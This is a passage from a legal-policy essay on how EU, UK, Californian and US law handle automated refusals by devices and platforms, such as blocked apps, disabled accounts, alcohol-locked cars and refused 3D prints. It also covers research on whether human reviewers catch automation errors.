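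Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. Freiesleben and colleagues argued, however, that explaining how different data would change a result doesn't necessarily show whether the decision was wrong.

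The credit agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court required the company to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see. The same arrangement would suit malware signals that a vendor keeps secret.

### The changes before the EU's legislators

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions.

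The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Device vendors would probably gain more from this change. Google's staff could not check 200 billion apps a day, but they could decide whether to close an account. Under a strict reading of "necessary", that counts against automating the closure.

The member states have resisted part of the plan. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise dated 21 May, still words Article 22 as a right and keeps human intervention and the right to contest. But it still appears to let a company automate a contract decision that a person could have made. Under this compromise, if several automated methods would be equally effective,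 the company should choose the least intrusive one.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Talks can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

Another part of the package could determine whether Article 22 covers some devices. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for a company that can identify the user but not for an independent recipient that can't. Critics cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* fear that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. An antivirus company that received only a file and a random installation number might then argue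 that it had no personal data and didn't have to provide human review. Google could hardly make the same argument about a phone whose owner had signed in by name.

### Four refusals under Article 22

The table shows how Article 22 applies to four kinds of refusal. The laws on cars and printers are American, so those rows describe what would happen if similar devices reached the EU.

| Refusal | Personal data | Likely controller | Significant effect |
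|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked app | Usually, if the check involves an account or device identifier | The vendor that sets the rule | Rarely for a user; possibly for a self-employed developer |
| Disabled account | Yes | The account provider | Yes, if it ends a contract |
| Car that won't start | Yes, if sensors examine the driver | Probably the carmaker | Possibly, if the driver loses work or it happens repeatedly |
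| Refused print | Only if the file or the refusal can be traced to someone | Probably the printer maker or checking service | Rarely |

The controller is harder to identify when a model runs locally and sends nothing to the vendor. The vendor may argue that it never handles the data. But if the vendor has fixed the model, the threshold and what happens after a match, the device's owner hasn't decided how the data are processed either. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that an advertising trade body could be a joint controller of data it couldn't access if, for its own purposes, it influenced how its members processed the data. A phone maker usually has more control over its own scanner than the trade body had over its members' processing.

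The vendor has a better argument that it is not the controller if it supplies a tool that the owner can configure or switch off, since the owner then makes more of the decisions. By that reasoning, a vendor that removes the override strengthens the case that it is the controller. The GDPR exempts people's purely personal activities, but that exemption doesn't extend to a company that controls the processing.

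The main obstacle for someone contesting a blocked app under Article 22 is showing that the block affects them significantly enough. Losing a game for a week is unlikely to be significant, but a blind person whose phone blocks the only screen reader that works for them has a much better case. A developer who works alone could point to lost income. A company that develops apps has no rights of its own under Article 22, because the GDPR protects only people.

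Article 22 applies most clearly to disabled accounts, but if a person reviews the case before the account is disabled, the user can lose the right to human review afterwards. The father whose medical photos led Google to disable his account lived in the United States. If he had lived in Europe, Google could have argued that the decision wasn't solely automated because its employees had looked at the photos.

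That argument works only if the employees really made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that in several of them their role was little more than symbolic.

The car's blood alcohol reading is probably health data. An automated decision based on health data also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If an EU law required such cars, it would need its own safeguards, such as a quick retest.

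The most private printer design could give the owner the fewest rights. A printer might process no personal data if it had no user account, checked files against a built-in list, kept no record and sent nothing to outside servers. Its owner would then have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the printer repeatedly refused to print harmless parts. The GDPR would apply to a cloud service that recorded every design under the owner's name, but the owner would still have to show that a refusal had a significant effect.

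### The AI Act's short list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people at the organisation using them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, reverse their output and stop them. Someone using a phone at home doesn't have an organisation's duties under the Act, and Article 14 gives that person no right of appeal.

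Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the organisation used a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 doesn't require the organisation to change the decision, and it excludes systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies.

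The list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not ordinary malware scanners, phone integrity checks or gun detectors in printers. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The list's credit scoring category also excludes AI that detects financial fraud. These exemptions depend on the system's purpose, so a fraud detector keeps its exemption even if it makes many mistakes.

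AI safety components in cars can be high-risk, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain rules under vehicle law. A camera that detects tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act, because the preamble treats fatigue as a physical state. The same reasoning should apply to drunkenness.

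Even for listed systems, the duties haven't started. The Council adopted a postponement on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. Article 86 relies on the same list, so it presumably has little practical effect before December 2027.

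### Platform laws and the vendors they cover

Three other EU laws deal with decisions by online platforms. They cover app stores and operating systems, but leave out many of the blocks described earlier.

| Law | Vendors and services it covers | Main protection | Decisions it probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Google, Apple and Microsoft as app store operators; cloud storage only in part | Reasons, and complaints that software can't decide alone | Blocks on apps from a developer's own website |
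| Digital Markets Act | Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, Microsoft for Windows | Limits on security restrictions | Blocks in macOS |
| Platform-to-business regulation | App stores that connect developers with consumers | Reasons, notice and a complaints system for developers | Driver signing, and certificates for Mac apps sold elsewhere |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a complete appeals process. A hosting service that removes content or suspends an account under its own rules must give specific reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Online platforms, which are services that spread users' content to the public, must also let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, which can't be decided solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt from the complaints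 rules. Users can also take disputes to a certified outside body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

A developer whose app Google removes from the Play Store can use this process. The developer probably can't use it if Play Protect blocks the same app after someone downloads it from the developer's website, because Google isn't hosting the app. The Act treats a private photo library as hosting but generally not as an online platform, so a user who lost only that service would get reasons for the decision but no guaranteed complaint procedure.

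The platform-to-business regulation gives developers similar rights against app stores. A store must explain a suspension by the time it takes effect, and normally give 30 days' notice before ending all service to a developer. Larger stores must also handle complaints within a reasonable time and tell each developer the outcome. The regulation probably doesn't apply when Google blocks a sideloaded app, because Google isn't acting as the store. If it did apply, Google's Play Protect appeal form would fall well short of the complaint rules, because it warns developers that they won't receive a response.

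The regulation also wouldn't have helped WireGuard's developer, because Microsoft was signing a driver, not selling it to consumers. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the member states want to repeal parts of the regulation. The Council of the EU's May text would keep its articles on suspensions and complaints.

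The Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", its term for the largest platforms (unrelated to Apple's Gatekeeper), to allow apps from outside their own stores. These companies may take measures to protect the integrity of the device or operating system, but only if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate, and the company must justify them. A separate clause allows measures that help users protect their own security, but only through settings "other than default settings".

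Liduma relies on that clause to argue that Google may offer developer verification but may not turn it on for users. The same argument could apply to Smart App Control, which can turn itself on after its trial period. Microsoft could reply that untrusted programs threaten Windows itself, so the clause on integrity applies instead. Because vendors could say this of almost any malware blocker, much depends on how narrowly the Commission and the courts read "integrity".

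The requirement of strict necessity also makes an absolute block difficult to justify if a block with a one-day override would protect the system almost as well. But the Act doesn't give users a review of an individual file, so they would have to persuade the Commission to act or go to a national court.

### Britain and California

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rule on automated decisions from February 2026. A company no longer needs to rely on a contract, consent or a specific law to make most significant automated decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene, and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it.

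A British vendor can therefore automate more decisions than a European one, but people have much the same rights after a decision is made. These rights might help an adult whose phone wrongly rejected their proof of age under the planned nudity filters, if losing some uses of the camera counted as a significant effect.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. A business that uses automated technology to make a significant decision without human involvement must generally let people opt out. One way to avoid this duty is to offer an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision.

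The rules define human review fairly strictly, but they limit significant decisions to those about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare. They don't cover an ordinary blocked app, a refused print job or a car that won't start. A bank's refusal to move money might qualify, but California's privacy law exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules wouldn't help many bank customers.

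California allows businesses to omit details from their explanations if disclosing them would weaken defences against security threats and fraud. This exemption alone does not justify denying a review.

Consumer groups wanted the rules to say more about appeals. When the rules were still a draft, Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025) urged the regulator in *Comments of Consumer Reports* to set out a rigorous appeal process. They cited a survey of 2,022 American adults in which 91% said they would want to correct wrong information that an algorithm had used to decide whether to interview them for a job. The survey is good evidence that people want to correct false data, but it doesn't show whether they would want the same rights over a malware scanner.

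### American limits on breaking a device's lock

If nobody will review a block, an owner may try to remove it. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Copyright Act can make this illegal even when the owner isn't copying anything. A device's software is a copyrighted work, and the law bans circumventing a lock that controls access to it. It also separately bans supplying tools for doing so. Using an override that the vendor provides, such as "Open Anyway" on a Mac, doesn't violate Section 1201 because the vendor permits it.

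Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions from the ban on circumvention. The set from October 2024 treats the devices in this comparison differently:

- The owner of a phone or tablet may break its lock to run lawfully obtained apps.
- People may bypass locks on a vehicle's software for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification.
- The owner of a 3D printer may bypass a lock that restricts which printing materials it accepts.

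The exemption for 3D printers doesn't cover removing software that blocks the printing of guns, even if it wrongly blocks a bracket. The exemption for vehicles might cover disabling an alcohol detector, but only if other laws allowed it. Phone owners have the clearest permission to alter their devices, although a bank can still reject an altered phone through remote attestation.

The exemptions also don't lift the ban on supplying tools. An engineer may be able to unlock a device alone, but a less skilled owner can't easily buy a program to do it. Under the law, an owner's ability to override a block therefore depends mostly on technical skill, which has little to do with whether the block was a mistake.

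### Whether a human reviewer catches the mistake

These laws rest on the assumption that a person will notice when the software is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When it missed one, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

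Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

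*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. It argued that such policies can make a faulty system look legitimate and can shift the blame to the reviewer.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but they tended to gain from working together when the person alone was better than the AI alone. This suggests that human review is more likely to help when the reviewer is better than the scanner at security decisions. That is most likely when the reviewer has evidence that the scanner lacked, such as an app's source code or answers from its publisher.

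None of these experiments tested appeals against device blocks. In an appeal, the reviewer hears from someone who believes the decision is wrong, which may make it easier for the reviewer to disagree with the scanner. But criminals can appeal too, so a reviewer who disagrees with the scanner too readily is also dangerous.

The earlier example of 1,000 blocked items, 835 harmless and 165 harmful, illustrates this. Suppose everyone appeals, recovering a harmless item is again a gain of 20, and releasing a harmful one is a loss of 2,000. The release rates are invented.

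| Reviewer | Harmless items released | Harmful items released | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually defers to the scanner | 25% | 2% | −2,425 |
| Judges independently, with the scanner's evidence only | 80% | 10% | −19,640 |
| Judges independently, with new evidence | 80% | 1% | +10,060 |

The deferential reviewer leaves most of the mistakes in place. The independent reviewer without new evidence corrects many more, but releases so much malware that the result is worse than with no review. Only the reviewer with new evidence improves the result, so a law that requires human review but doesn't let the person contesting the decision submit evidence may achieve little.

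A vendor could reduce deference by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the scanner's verdict. It could also measure deference by mixing in harmless files deliberately labelled as malware and counting how many the reviewers released. If they released very few, that would be evidence that their involvement wasn't meaningful, and the vendor's decisions might still count as solely automated under Article 22.
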